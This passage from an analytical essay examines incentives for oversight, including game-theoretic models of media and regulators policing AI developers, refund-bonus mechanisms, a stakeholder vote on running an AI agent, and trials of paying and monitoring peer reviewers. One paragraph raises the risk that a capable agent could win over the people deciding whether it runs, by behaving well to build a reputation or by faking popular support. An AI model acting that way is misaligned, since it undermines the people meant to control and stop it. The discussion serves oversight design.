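A low-cost investigation is worthwhile once more than about 17% of users follow recommendations. A high-cost one would be worthwhile only if b + w exceeded 10, even if all users followed them. The model leaves out retaliation, which would raise these thresholds. For example, an expected legal loss of 2 would raise the threshold for a low-cost investigation to 83% of users.

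The players don't calculate any of this. As in the simulations of private regulators by Bova and colleagues, they imitate others in the same role who earn more. A commentator compares her payoff with that of a randomly chosen colleague and copies him with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more he earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. With β = 0.1, which most of the simulations use, a guesser in the first row of the table would copy an investigator 56% of the time. Now and then a player also switches at random. In a very large population, the share x of commentators who investigate changes at the rate x(1 − x)[ym(b + w) − c], so it grows whenever investigating pays.

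If commentators investigate developers and gain from doing so, the game can settle into a state where users follow recommendations, developers make safe products, and regulators do nothing because there are no unsafe developers to catch. If commentators investigate regulators instead, all four groups can do their jobs. This outcome also requires the fine to exceed the cost of safety, and regulators to gain more from AI use than effective regulation costs them.

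When commentators gain little reputation by being right and lose little by being wrong, factual reporting collapses and unsafe products spread. A large reward for being right does not always prevent this. If unsafe AI harms its users, there is another stable state in which nobody investigates, nobody uses AI and every developer is careless. The first honest commentator would then pay for an investigation that nobody reads. Most of the simulations avoid this state by assuming that even unsafe AI benefits users a little, so users always have a reason to listen to commentators.

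The model also assumes that commentators are penalized for their mistakes, which requires readers to find out who was right. This is plausible when a chatbot recommends glue on pizza, but much less so when a flaw is hidden and nobody else looks for it.

Balabanova and her co-authors also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles after reading the payoffs. The simulated commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. Contrary to the theory, the simulated regulators mostly made no effort even when commentators were investigating them. The choices language models make from a list of payoffs are weak evidence of how journalists behave.

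### When readers pay for good reporting

Correia da Fonseca and his co-authors, an overlapping team, leave regulators out of their model and pass the cost of investigation on to users. A user can pay for good media, follow free media that recommend at random, always adopt AI products, or never adopt them.

In one example, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user and an unsafe one is worth −0.8. Good media cost 0.05 and are right 90% of the time. The best choice then depends on how many products are already safe.

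| Products that are safe | Never adopt | Always adopt | Follow free media | Pay for good media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.56 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| 60% | 0 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Paying for good media is the best choice for users only when between about 30% and 88% of products are safe. Below that range they do better avoiding AI, and above it trusting every product.

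Developers in this example earn 0.4 from each adoption and pay 0.2 extra to make a product safe. Only users of good media treat safe and unsafe products differently, so developers profit from safety only if more than 62.5% of users follow good media. Users who always adopt benefit from this without paying, like the drivers in the volunteer's dilemma who leave the phone call to somebody else.

The result is a cycle. Good media make safety profitable, so most products become safe. Users then stop paying for good media and adopt every product, so developers cut corners on safety, and good media become worth paying for again.

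Some populations never enter the cycle. In the example, the cycle continued when half the developers were safe at the start, but when only 45% were, the population collapsed to a state where all products were unsafe and nobody used them. With slightly different costs, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to collapse. Smaller simulated populations could recover because some players occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

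Cooperation also broke down when good media cost users more than about 0.35, or when safety cost developers more than about 0.25. If a foundation paid for the reporting and made it free, good media would be users' best choice in the example when between 18% and 95% of products were safe. Above 95%, users would stop following even free reporting, because it sometimes warns them against safe products.

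The model assumes that each user follows a single source, that no source is biased and that only the user of a product can be harmed. So it doesn't fit a discriminatory hiring program, because the employer uses the program but the applicants are harmed.

Users can also check products themselves. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often. In one strategy, users check every time until the developer has behaved well for a set number of rounds, then only occasionally. For example, a user who checks the first 10 of 100 uses and then one in ten would make about 19 checks instead of 100. In their model, safe and widely used AI requires penalties that exceed the extra cost of safety, and checking costs low enough that users keep doing some checks. If users stop checking altogether, developers can profit by becoming careless.

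### Refunds, bonuses and the motive to wait

A community can collect contributions for an investigation and go ahead only if enough people join, rather than leaving each person to decide whether to investigate. Economists developed this idea for public goods. The example in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) is a dike, which protects all the neighbors, including those who paid nothing.

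A provision point is a threshold that support must reach before a project goes ahead. If pledges fall short, everyone gets a refund. This means nobody pays for an unfinished project, but people still have a motive to wait. If everyone expects the others to give nothing, nobody has a reason to pledge. A threshold can also control when an intermediary releases people's names.

As a remedy, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1998 paying contributors a bonus if the campaign fails. In the version in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014), contributors share a fixed bonus in proportion to their pledges. Someone who values the project at θ and pledges x gets θ − x if it succeeds. If it fails, she gets her pledge back plus (x/X)B, where X is the total pledged and B is the total bonus.

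Suppose a dike costs $300, ten neighbors each value it at $60, and those who pledge share a $60 bonus if the campaign fails. If nobody else pledges, a neighbor who pledges $1 gets it back plus the whole bonus, so a campaign with no pledges is no longer stable. As pledges approach $300, a neighbor who has pledged $30 would gain $30 from the dike but only about $6 from failure, so she wants the campaign to succeed.

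A bonus of $400 would backfire, because she would get about $40 if the project failed. According to a theorem in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016), the bonus must not exceed the project's total value minus its cost, so the limit here is $300.

The bonus still gives people no reason to pledge early. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) explains that if timing doesn't affect the bonus, everyone waits until just before the deadline and the project may fail. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) presents bonuses that are smaller for people who contribute later.

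Experiments with people support early bonuses, though in crowdfunding rather than AI oversight. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), groups of ten pledged money to projects in two-minute campaigns. A 20% bonus for pledges in the first half raised the success rate by more than 50% compared with no bonus. People kept pledging in the second half, when new pledges no longer earned a bonus. When all pledges earned a bonus, people rushed to pledge at the end, and some campaigns failed because people misjudged what others would do.

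This is good evidence that a bonus can get people to commit early. But every participant placed a positive value on the projects, whereas some people affected by an AI agent may want to stop it.

### Voting for or against an AI agent with contributions

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models stakeholders who may support or oppose running an AI agent, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. In each period, verified stakeholders can contribute a special currency either to let the agent run or to stop it. If the supporters win, the agent gets a limited budget of computing power, and the hardware stops it when the budget or the time runs out.

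To keep one rich person from deciding the outcome, Chandra and his co-authors add up the square roots of the contributions on each side and square the total. In their example, five supporters give 4 each, which counts as (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, and one objector gives 36, which counts as 6² = 36. The supporters win even though they gave only 20 in total.

The rule gives people with little to spend a stronger reason to take part. A sixth supporter who gave only 1 would raise the supporters' count from 100 to 121. In the participation condition, this raises p, the chance of making a difference, for a small direct cost.

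The rule also makes false identities valuable. If the objector posed as five people giving 7.2 each, his 36 would count as 180 and he would win. The model therefore needs a reliable way to verify that each contributor is a different person. Verification would not stop him from giving the currency to four real friends to contribute for him, and Chandra and his co-authors leave such collusion for others to solve.

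Supporters must reach a minimum count and lead the objectors by a set margin, which is larger for starting the agent than for keeping it running. Suppose the minimum is 60 and the margin is 50 to start and 20 to continue. The five supporters lead by 64, so the agent starts. If one drops out in the next period, the other four count as 64 and lead by 28, which is enough to keep the agent running but not to start it.

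If the agent doesn't run, contributors get a refund and a bonus, which is larger for those who contributed early. A supporter risks nothing by committing before she knows what others will do, and she loses part of the bonus by waiting. But the bonus has to be smaller than her gain if the agent runs. Someone who values the agent at 10 and gives 4 gains 6 if it runs, so a bonus of 7 would make her want it stopped. In theory, a worthwhile crowdfunding campaign never has to pay its bonuses, but here they are due every time the objectors win, so someone has to fund them.

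Objectors fare worse if they lose. The operator spends their contributions too, so the objector in the example would lose 36 and still have to live with the agent. If a later review confirms that the agent harmed her, she can receive compensation from a bond the company posted, but only if she contributed against the agent. Even a token contribution qualifies, so an objector who expects to lose has reason to give very little.

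### What the stakeholder model proves and leaves open

Chandra and his co-authors prove that people the agent harms have no reason to support it, and that people it benefits have no reason to oppose it if their contribution and bonus together are no more than the agent is worth to them. Contributing early is never worse than contributing late if others don't react to the timing.

Their main theorem is that the agent runs exactly when the weighted support people are willing to give reaches the minimum and the required margin. The theorem assumes that everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else. It applies only to an efficient equilibrium and excludes outcomes in which everyone stays out. The proof treats an objector who is bound to lose as no worse off if she contributes fully, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the operator spends her contribution.

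These models leave open whether the method would still work if the AI agent tried to manipulate it. Unlike a dike that neighbors pay for, a capable agent might win over the people who decide whether it runs, either by behaving well while it builds a reputation or by creating the appearance of popular support. Judging harm by verified outcomes rather than public opinion would help. But hardware can confirm only which model ran and how much computing power it used, not whether it treated people badly, so someone trustworthy would still have to decide whether harm occurred.

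Chandra and his co-authors exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, because stopping an agent after such harm would be too late. They also consider consumer chatbots a poor fit, partly because a chatbot has no clearly defined community of stakeholders. Even for suitable agents, stakeholders cannot vote to exceed a safety limit that is based on separate evaluations. The model takes that limit as given, so it does not explain who would pay the evaluators or why they would agree to the work.

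## Paying and monitoring peer reviewers

Scientific journals have offered reviewers real money, whereas the models of journalists and stakeholders rely on invented payoffs. Like auditing, reviewing takes skill and time, usually pays nothing, and is easy to decline. Researchers also use it to check each other's work on AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026).

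Auditing a company differs from peer review in ways that limit the comparison. An auditor may have to extract information from a company that would rather hide it, while a reviewer receives a finished paper from authors who want it judged. Some journals ask for signed reviews, but journals usually keep the reviewer's name from the authors. A reviewer therefore has little reason to fear retaliation, and qL in the participation condition is close to zero. The experiments can show how payment affects people who are short of time, but not whether it would persuade someone who expects a lawsuit.

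### Deadlines, cash and publicity

In the best-known experiment, reported in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly divided 1,500 reviewers for the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One group had six weeks to deliver their reports, and another had four. A third group had four weeks and would earn $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each reviewer took.

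The shorter deadline made reviewers considerably faster, at no cost to the journal. Cash made them faster still, by about eight days at the median. Publicity had a smaller effect, but it worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and money. None of the three had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. After the payments stopped, reviewers who had been paid were no slower than those who had only had the short deadline. Shen and colleagues worried that rewards would weaken user auditors' existing motives, and this result is some evidence against that kind of effect.

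Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, describe a later trial of a larger payment at the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine*, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The journal offered $250 with every invitation to review a research article for two weeks, then offered nothing for the next two, and kept alternating. It paid reviewers when they delivered the review.

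| | No offer | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 144 (47.8%) | 218 (52.7%) |
| Reviews completed, as a share of invitations | 127 (42.2%) | 206 (49.8%) |
| Reviews completed, as a share of acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could be due to chance (P = 0.20). The difference in completed reviews is better supported (P = 0.04), and part of it arose because paid reviewers who accepted were more likely to finish than unpaid ones. If both groups had finished at the unpaid reviewers' rate, the offer would have raised completions by about 4 percentage points instead of 7.6.

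Those extra reviews were expensive, because the journal also paid everyone who would have reviewed for free. For every 100 invitations with an offer of payment, it got about 50 reviews and paid roughly $12,400. Without the offer it would have had about 42, so each additional review cost more than $1,600. An editor could have reached 50 by sending 118 unpaid invitations, with some extra work and delay. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, estimates that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year, and suggests that payment may be most useful when speed matters, as in a public health emergency.

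Even the modest effect warrants caution. The trial's supplement, *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), puts the journal's completion rate at 54% of invitations in the first half of 2023, before anyone was offered money, which is higher than the rate in either group. The earlier figure may cover other kinds of article, but it suggests that the rate can drift by more than the payment changed it. Such drift matters because the journal alternated the offer by fortnight instead of randomizing each invitation. The researchers had also planned the trial to reliably detect a difference of about 9 to 11 points, which is larger than the one they found.

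The quality scores are mildly reassuring. On the journal's scale, 71 to 80 meant the comments helped the editor decide, and 50 or less meant the reviewer seemed not to have read the paper. But editors scored only 205 of the 333 reviews, so some of the rest could have been careless. The trial also ended in March 2024, when AI tools were much worse at writing a convincing review than they are now.

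*Duration and quality of the peer review process* cites an older study by Thompson and colleagues that also found faster responses when reviewers were paid. The median time to a journal's first response fell from 90 days to 70, and the share of first responses that took more than six months fell from 16% to 1%. Reducing very long delays may matter more to authors than taking a day or two off the median. Thompson and colleagues could not compare the quality of the reports.

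Certificates seem to motivate reviewers less than cash does. A business and economics journal at a Romanian university emailed scientists to ask whether they would join its pool of reviewers. *Are non-monetary rewards effective in attracting peer reviewers?* describes the reward as an acknowledgment in the journal and a certificate on request. The journal offered some scientists no reward and offered the others the reward for joining, for completing a review, or for the quality and number of their reviews. The offers did not raise the share who agreed to join, according to LSE's *Rewarding peer reviewers a problem of adverse selection* (2018). Agreeing to be on a list takes almost no effort, so the result is weak evidence about whether a certificate would help someone finish a hard review.

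### Contracts that depend on quality

The journal *Biology Open* went further than *Critical Care Medicine* by hiring reviewers before any paper arrived and paying only for adequate work. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes the two contracts the journal tried in 2024. Freelancers earned £220 per manuscript and had one business day to accept or decline each request. Reviewers on a retainer earned £600 a quarter and had to accept every request, up to three manuscripts, so they earned £200 per manuscript if they reviewed three and more if they reviewed fewer.

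The reviewers all had four working days to deliver their reviews. The editor then scored each review 100 if it was helpful, 50 if the reviewer needed guidance, or 0. A reviewer who got 0 received no pay and no further invitations under the scheme.

The journal made this its normal system in 2025. *Biology Open 2025* (Gorelick, 2026) reports that the median time from submission to a first decision with reviews fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days. For the scheme itself, Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports an average of just over five working days, down from more than seven weeks. A contract probably saves most of this time because editors no longer have to search for a reviewer. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine*, for example, sent a median of five invitations per manuscript.

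The journal's acceptance rate stayed between 33% and 35%, which Gorelick, its editor-in-chief, takes as evidence that the reviews stayed rigorous. A steady rate doesn't show this, because a journal could accept a third of its papers and still choose the wrong ones. The editors' scores would be better evidence, but his editorial doesn't report how many reviews got 100, 50 or 0. There was also no control group, and the journal introduced a public scoring rubric and began publishing reviews at around the same time. Some papers still went through ordinary review because nobody under contract knew the subject. This problem would be worse in a field with few qualified people, such as AI auditing.

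### Declining, shirking or working

An editor who withholds pay from bad reviews has to recognize them. That was easier when writing a plausible review required reading the paper. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, presents a mathematical model of reviewers who can decline an invitation, read the paper properly, or shirk by submitting a report that an AI wrote. Their payoffs are:

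- Decline: 0
- Work: R + ψ − c
- Shirk: S = R + ψg(1 − p) − ℓp

R and p have different meanings here than in the participation condition. R is the net reward for accepting, before the reviewer has written anything. It is negative in the model because the deadlines and paperwork are a nuisance. ψ is what the reviewer gains from a report that looks like a real evaluation, and g, between 0 and 1, is how much an AI's report looks like one. c is the effort of reading the paper, which is smaller for conscientious people. p is the chance that the editor detects shirking, in which case the reviewer loses the gain from appearances and also incurs a penalty, ℓ.

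If R = −1 and ψ = 2, then without detection S = 2g − 1, so shirking beats declining once g exceeds 0.5. If the editor catches a quarter of shirkers (p = 0.25) and the penalty is 1, S becomes 1.5g − 1.25, and g must exceed about 0.83 for shirking to beat declining.

Suppose the editor invites ten people whose effort costs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. Each person chooses the option with the highest payoff.

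| AI capability (g) | No detection | Known detection (p = 0.25, ℓ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 work, 5 decline | 5 work, 5 decline |
| 0.6 | 4 work, 6 shirk | 5 work, 5 decline |
| 0.8 | 2 work, 8 shirk | 5 work, 5 decline |
| 1.0 | 10 shirk | 4 work, 6 shirk |

As g rises from 0.4 to 0.6 without detection, acceptances double from five to ten, while the number of people who read the paper falls to four. An editor who looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that recruitment had improved. Average effort falls in two stages. At the threshold of 0.5, the people who had been declining accept but shirk, while those who had been working keep working. Above 0.5, shirking has a positive payoff, and the less conscientious workers switch to it.

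The right-hand column assumes that reviewers know about the detection and fear it. Hakobyan's main analysis assumes they don't, so the editor only discards the reports she catches. With g = 0.6, she would discard on average 1.5 of the six AI reports. The share of genuine reviews would rise from 40% to 47%, but there would still be only four genuine reviews. Detection helps much more when it changes reviewers' decisions.

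In the model, the form of payment matters too. In the same example, with g = 0.3 and no detection, five people work and five decline. A fee worth 0.5 for accepting raises R to −0.5. Seven people now work, but shirking yields 0.1, so the other three accept and shirk. If the editor instead pays the 0.5 only for a report that looks genuine, ψ rises to 2.5. Seven people again work, but shirking would yield −0.25, so the other three decline. This favors *Biology Open*'s contracts over a flat fee for accepting, as long as AI reports are fairly easy to tell from real ones. At g = 0.5, either kind of fee would attract shirkers.

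In Hakobyan's model, authors are better off when reviewers shirk, and would object to monitoring. Careful reviewing gives them a reason to spend time polishing their papers, and nobody gains because every author does it. Under the model's assumptions, an editor who introduces detection should also accept a larger share of papers, to make up for the extra polishing. Even then, Hakobyan says, getting the journal back to where it was before AI would take tools outside the model, such as paying reviewers or enforceable bans on AI.

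The model is a useful warning, though Hakobyan hasn't tested it on data. It treats an AI-written report as pure noise, which is probably too harsh now that AI systems can find real errors in papers. It also allows only two levels of effort, so it leaves out the reviewer who skims a paper and, without using AI, writes that it "needs more experiments." Software that detects AI text will not catch this kind of shirking.

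### Compulsory reviewing at machine-learning conferences

Instead of relying on volunteers, many AI conferences now use reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to also review. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refuting flawed papers, calls reviewers under this system "conscripts".

The rules vary in how many authors they cover:

- The language-technology conference EMNLP required every eligible author to be available in 2025, apart from extreme circumstances such as parental leave. Eligible authors are those with at least a few papers at recognized venues.
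- The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required each paper in 2026 to nominate one qualified reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers to review or help organize, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, explain. Authors could apply to ICML for exemptions.
- ICLR's 2026 rules also used nominated reviewers. If the organizers judge the nominee irresponsible, they reject the paper, according to *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025).

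According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject every submission co-authored by a reviewer who neglects their duties, whatever the submission's merit. Neglect includes missing deadlines without notice, breaking the rules on AI and submitting low-quality reviews. ICML also offered free registration to the top 25% of reviewers.

A nomination rule gives authors a reason to pick the co-author most likely to do the job on time. This may help select good reviewers, though the most dependable co-author isn't always the one who knows the subject best. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* treats the choice as a mathematical problem of minimizing the risk of rejection across many papers.

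The example with ten reviewers shows what might happen if authors had to review. Let g be 0.4, too low to tempt a volunteer, and suppose that an author who refuses to review loses her own paper, which is worth 3 to her. Nobody then refuses. A reviewer who shirks now loses 0.2. One of the five former refusers would lose less than that by working, so she works, and the other four shirk. The conference gets six real reviews instead of five, along with four worthless ones.

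Punishing shirkers by rejecting their papers (ℓ = 3) changes this if they are likely enough to be caught. All ten reviewers work when the probability of being caught is p = 0.25, but four still shirk when p = 0.01. Compulsory reviewing could therefore work fairly well in principle, but it depends far more on detecting shirkers than on the severity of the penalty.

### What the penalties caught

Zhong (2026) argues against universal conscription in *Position*, an opinion paper that appeared at ICML itself, calling it "a slow-acting poison". Some authors contributed only one specialized part of a paper and are poorly equipped to review others. People who know they have no time can't say so. When the AAAI conference assigned reviewers papers outside their field for 2026, it told them to do their best. Zhong expects such reviewers to do just enough to keep their own papers from being rejected.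 The system behind EMNLP's reviews softened its rule in July 2025 to let people who lacked the expertise ask for an exemption.

This is plausible and matches the four shirkers in the example, but Zhong does not measure reviews by conscripts and volunteers. Zhong also does not want reviewing to be fully voluntary, since the system would collapse if everyone could opt out freely.

In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones. Zhong takes the small number as a sign that the penalty reaches only the worst offenders, but it could also mean that the threat deterred most people from neglecting their reviews. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the quality of reviews before and after the penalty was introduced.

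ICML's enforcement in 2026 produced much larger numbers. Its organizers let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. The organizers then marked the submitted papers so that the marking would show up in a review if the reviewer had simply given the paper to a chatbot and copied its answer.

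*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML's organizers found 795 reviews that violated its LLM policies, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were the nominated reviewers for 497 papers, and ICML rejected those papers, about 2% of all submissions, as a result. A person checked every flagged review, and the organizers put the chance of having wrongly flagged even one at 0.0001.

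It is striking that so many people broke a rule they had agreed to, with their own papers at stake. But the 1% figure is an unreliable measure of shirking. The detection method was easy to get around and was public for most of the review period, so it caught mainly careless people. The figure also leaves out everyone who worked under the permissive policy and anyone who wrote a thoughtless review by hand. It may also count some people who did not shirk, since a reviewer could have read the paper closely and then let a chatbot write the text. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews.

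ICML's figures are nearly enough to test whether reviewers who are required to serve shirk more than volunteers. Of the 506 people caught, 108 were not nominated reviewers for any paper still under consideration. If ICML also published how many nominated and other reviewers worked under the ban, anyone could compare the two rates. A higher rate among nominated reviewers would support Zhong, although the two groups may differ in experience and in how many papers they had to review.

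Enforcement also disrupted the conference's review process. The organizers deleted the offending reviews, and all reviews by 51 people who had used AI for more than half of theirs, so some papers needed new reviewers at short notice. The organizers also expected some reviewers whose papers they had just rejected to stop responding. ICLR was more permissive in 2026. It allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, and it planned penalties for those who did not.

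Zhong compares rejecting papers to a felony charge and proposes smaller penalties and rewards for everyday behavior. Reviewers would earn "OpenReview Points", named after the website many conferences use to manage reviews. A standard review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another 3. Reviewers could exchange 5 points for a release from an assigned review duty, 50 for an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper, and 100 for a free conference registration.

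Letting people buy a release from reviewing would spare those who know they would do a bad job from having to choose between shirking and losing a paper. But the suggested prices need work. At ICLR's average of about four reviews per person, someone who earned only the standard rate would need to serve at about 24 conferences to get one free registration. More importantly, reviewers would earn the standard point for completing a review whether or not they read the paper. Because the bonus for outstanding reviewers is only 3 points, someone who submitted four quick AI-written reviews would earn as much as someone who wrote a single excellent one.

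## Naming reviewers or keeping them anonymous

ICML could reject reviewers' own papers when they broke its rules because it knew who the reviewers were, though the authors whose work they reviewed did not. Journals call this anonymous review, but "confidential review" is more accurate.

The effect of hiding a reviewer's name depends on who would otherwise learn it. An author who knows the name can take revenge when the reviewer submits her own paper. Readers can attack her or give her credit. The organizer needs her name to pay or penalize her. Her employer seldom cares how she judged a stranger's paper, but it does care when it is the company under examination, as OpenAI was for the three employees it dismissed.

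Experimenters have revealed reviewers' names to authors, to fellow reviewers and to the public. They have not tested hiding names from employers, and in their trials the journal always knew who the reviewers were.

### How many reviewers fear exposure

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,385 ICLR conference participants. Some machine-learning conferences publish reviews without the reviewers' names. About 35% of respondents feared that someone could still identify them, and about 45% did not.

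Fear of being identified did not seem to depend on seniority among the 1,799 people in the breakdown by career stage. This is surprising, because a doctoral student usually has more to lose from an angry professor than the reverse. However, the question was only about being identified, so a student and a professor could be equally afraid of it and still expect very different losses.

Willingness to comment openly was a better guide to how much respondents feared being identified as reviewers. When asked about commenting on papers they had neither written nor reviewed, 24% of respondents were comfortable using their names, 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. In a breakdown of 2,039 answers, those comfortable using their names were much less afraid of being identified.

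Taken literally, these answers mean that requiring names would cut the share of willing commenters from 68% to 24%. The actual drop might be smaller. ICLR required names on comments in 2013. In a survey about that conference, 45% said they had commented happily, 15% said they had commented despite discomfort, and 40% said they had held back.

Most reviewers said publishing reviews did not change how critical they were, while about 12% said they became more critical and 6% less critical. But among those who strongly feared identification, 26% became less critical and 17% became more critical. Some said they feared retaliation, and others wanted to avoid public fights.

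These are self-reports from only about 11% of ICLR's reviewers. ICLR also publishes all its reviews, so people who dislike the practice may have been less likely to take part in the conference.

### What happened when reviewers had to sign

The best evidence on refusals comes from a randomized trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999). The researchers invited two reviewers for each of 125 papers and asked one, chosen at random, for permission to reveal their name to the paper's authors. Of those asked, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous.

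The 12-point difference is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 24 points. Two earlier trials had found no significant effect on refusals. If the estimate is right, though, the *BMJ* lost more reviewers through signing than *Critical Care Medicine* seems to have gained by offering $250. Nine of the 44 people who declined in the signed group gave opposition to open review as their main reason.

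Editors rated signed and anonymous reviews almost equally, at an average of 3.09 and 3.06 out of 5, without knowing which were which. Both groups of reviewers spent similar amounts of time on their reviews. Those who signed recommended publication slightly more often (56% against 51%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial also showed why critical reviewers might want to stay anonymous. Before they knew whether the *BMJ* would publish their papers, authors gave an average rating of 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to the others. Editors rated the two kinds about equally. A reviewer who recommends rejection can therefore expect the author to think less of her review, even when it is good.

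In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) combined this trial with others in which authors or fellow reviewers would learn the reviewer's name. Naming reviewers improved review quality by 0.14 standard deviations. That is about a tenth of a point on the *BMJ*'s scale, and the journal's researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to editors.

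Naming reviewers had a larger effect on their verdicts. It multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 0.56. If 40% of anonymous reviewers recommended rejection, about 27% of named ones would, with a confidence interval of 18% to 39%. Results varied a good deal between trials.

Van Rooyen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 221 reviewers received the same paper. Reviewers whose names the authors would learn were no better at finding its errors than anonymous reviewers. So reviewers seem somewhat more willing to criticize when authors don't know their names, but mainly in their verdicts. These trials did not establish which verdicts were right, so anonymous reviewers may have been more honest or just harsher.

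**Putting signed reviews online.** In a later *BMJ* trial, which began in November 1999, all reviewers signed their reports to the authors. Half were also told, after agreeing to review, that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. These reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on a review, compared with 157 for the others, but van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*, found no difference in quality.

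No one who had agreed to take part dropped out after learning this, but 55% of the 1,039 people invited had already declined after reading about the study. This stage had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many declined because they objected to publicity and how many because they were busy. Those who remained were probably less bothered by publicity than the average reviewer.

The *BMJ* had fewer problems with signed review than the trials might suggest. *Is open peer review the fairest system*, which argues for signing, says that only a handful of reviewers a year gave signing as their reason for declining. The journal also invited authors and reviewers to report harm from the policy in confidence, and received one report in nearly five years.

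A reviewer who fears an author can decline by saying she is busy, so these numbers may be too low. The *BMJ*'s researchers also point out that general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, which makes feuds less likely than in a small field. AI evaluation is a small field, and a developer can do more harm to a critic than a medical author can.

### Publishing the review without the name

A journal can publish a review without naming the reviewer. Five Elsevier journals tried this in a pilot that ended in 2017. They told reviewers in the invitation that their reports would be published with any accepted paper, and let them choose whether to sign them.

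*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewers before and during the pilot and found no significant effect on acceptance of invitations after adjusting for the trend. The share who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but acceptance was already falling from year to year, and it also fell at similar journals outside the pilot. The tone of the reports barely changed.

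This is fairly good evidence that publishing reports does not deter reviewers if they can stay anonymous. It is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial, because the journals in the pilot had agreed to join it.

Only 8.1% of Elsevier's reviewers let the journal publish their names with their reports, which anyone could read. When the *British Journal of Psychiatry* asked its reviewers whether they would sign, 76% agreed, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, but signing there meant letting authors know their names, not publishing them.

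After writing their reports, Elsevier's reviewers chose whether to be named, and those who said yes had given much more positive recommendations. A reader who trusted only signed reports would therefore get too favorable a picture of the papers. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of earlier research, includes a finding that signed reports were 15% longer at a publisher where signing was optional. Self-selection makes this finding hard to interpret too, because reviewers may sign when they are proud of their work.

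### The OpenReview leak

On November 27, 2025, reviewers who thought they were anonymous learned that a bug in the OpenReview website had exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and the senior reviewers who oversee them. According to ICLR's timeline, OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after ICLR heard of it. An hour later, ICLR learned that a dataset covering 10,000 of its submissions, about half the total, was already circulating.

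ICLR's reviewers were in the middle of discussions with authors. In its retrospective, the conference says it immediately began to receive reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment. The collusion attempts show that an author who knows a reviewer's name can offer favors as well as make threats, so hiding the name protects the review from both.

ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its own language-technology reviews as very minor, because reviewers had finished nearly all of them by the time of the leak. The leak could have influenced only a few very late reviews.

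Organizers responded by threatening to punish people who misused the names. ACL, the association behind several language-technology conferences, warned of suspended accounts, rejected papers and multiyear bans. On December 15, as it began recruiting reviewers for 2026, ICML promised in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) that it would not tolerate harassment or threats.

The reports to ICLR show that retaliation against reviewers is a real danger, but they don't show how common it is or whether reviewers became less critical. The dataset covered only some of ICLR's submissions, so ICLR could investigate by comparing how often reviewers inside and outside the dataset raised their scores after the leak, and how many in each group agreed to review the following year. The survey by Rao and colleagues closed on September 7, before the leak, so its 35% figure may well understate how afraid reviewers are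 now.

### When people contribute more because others can see them

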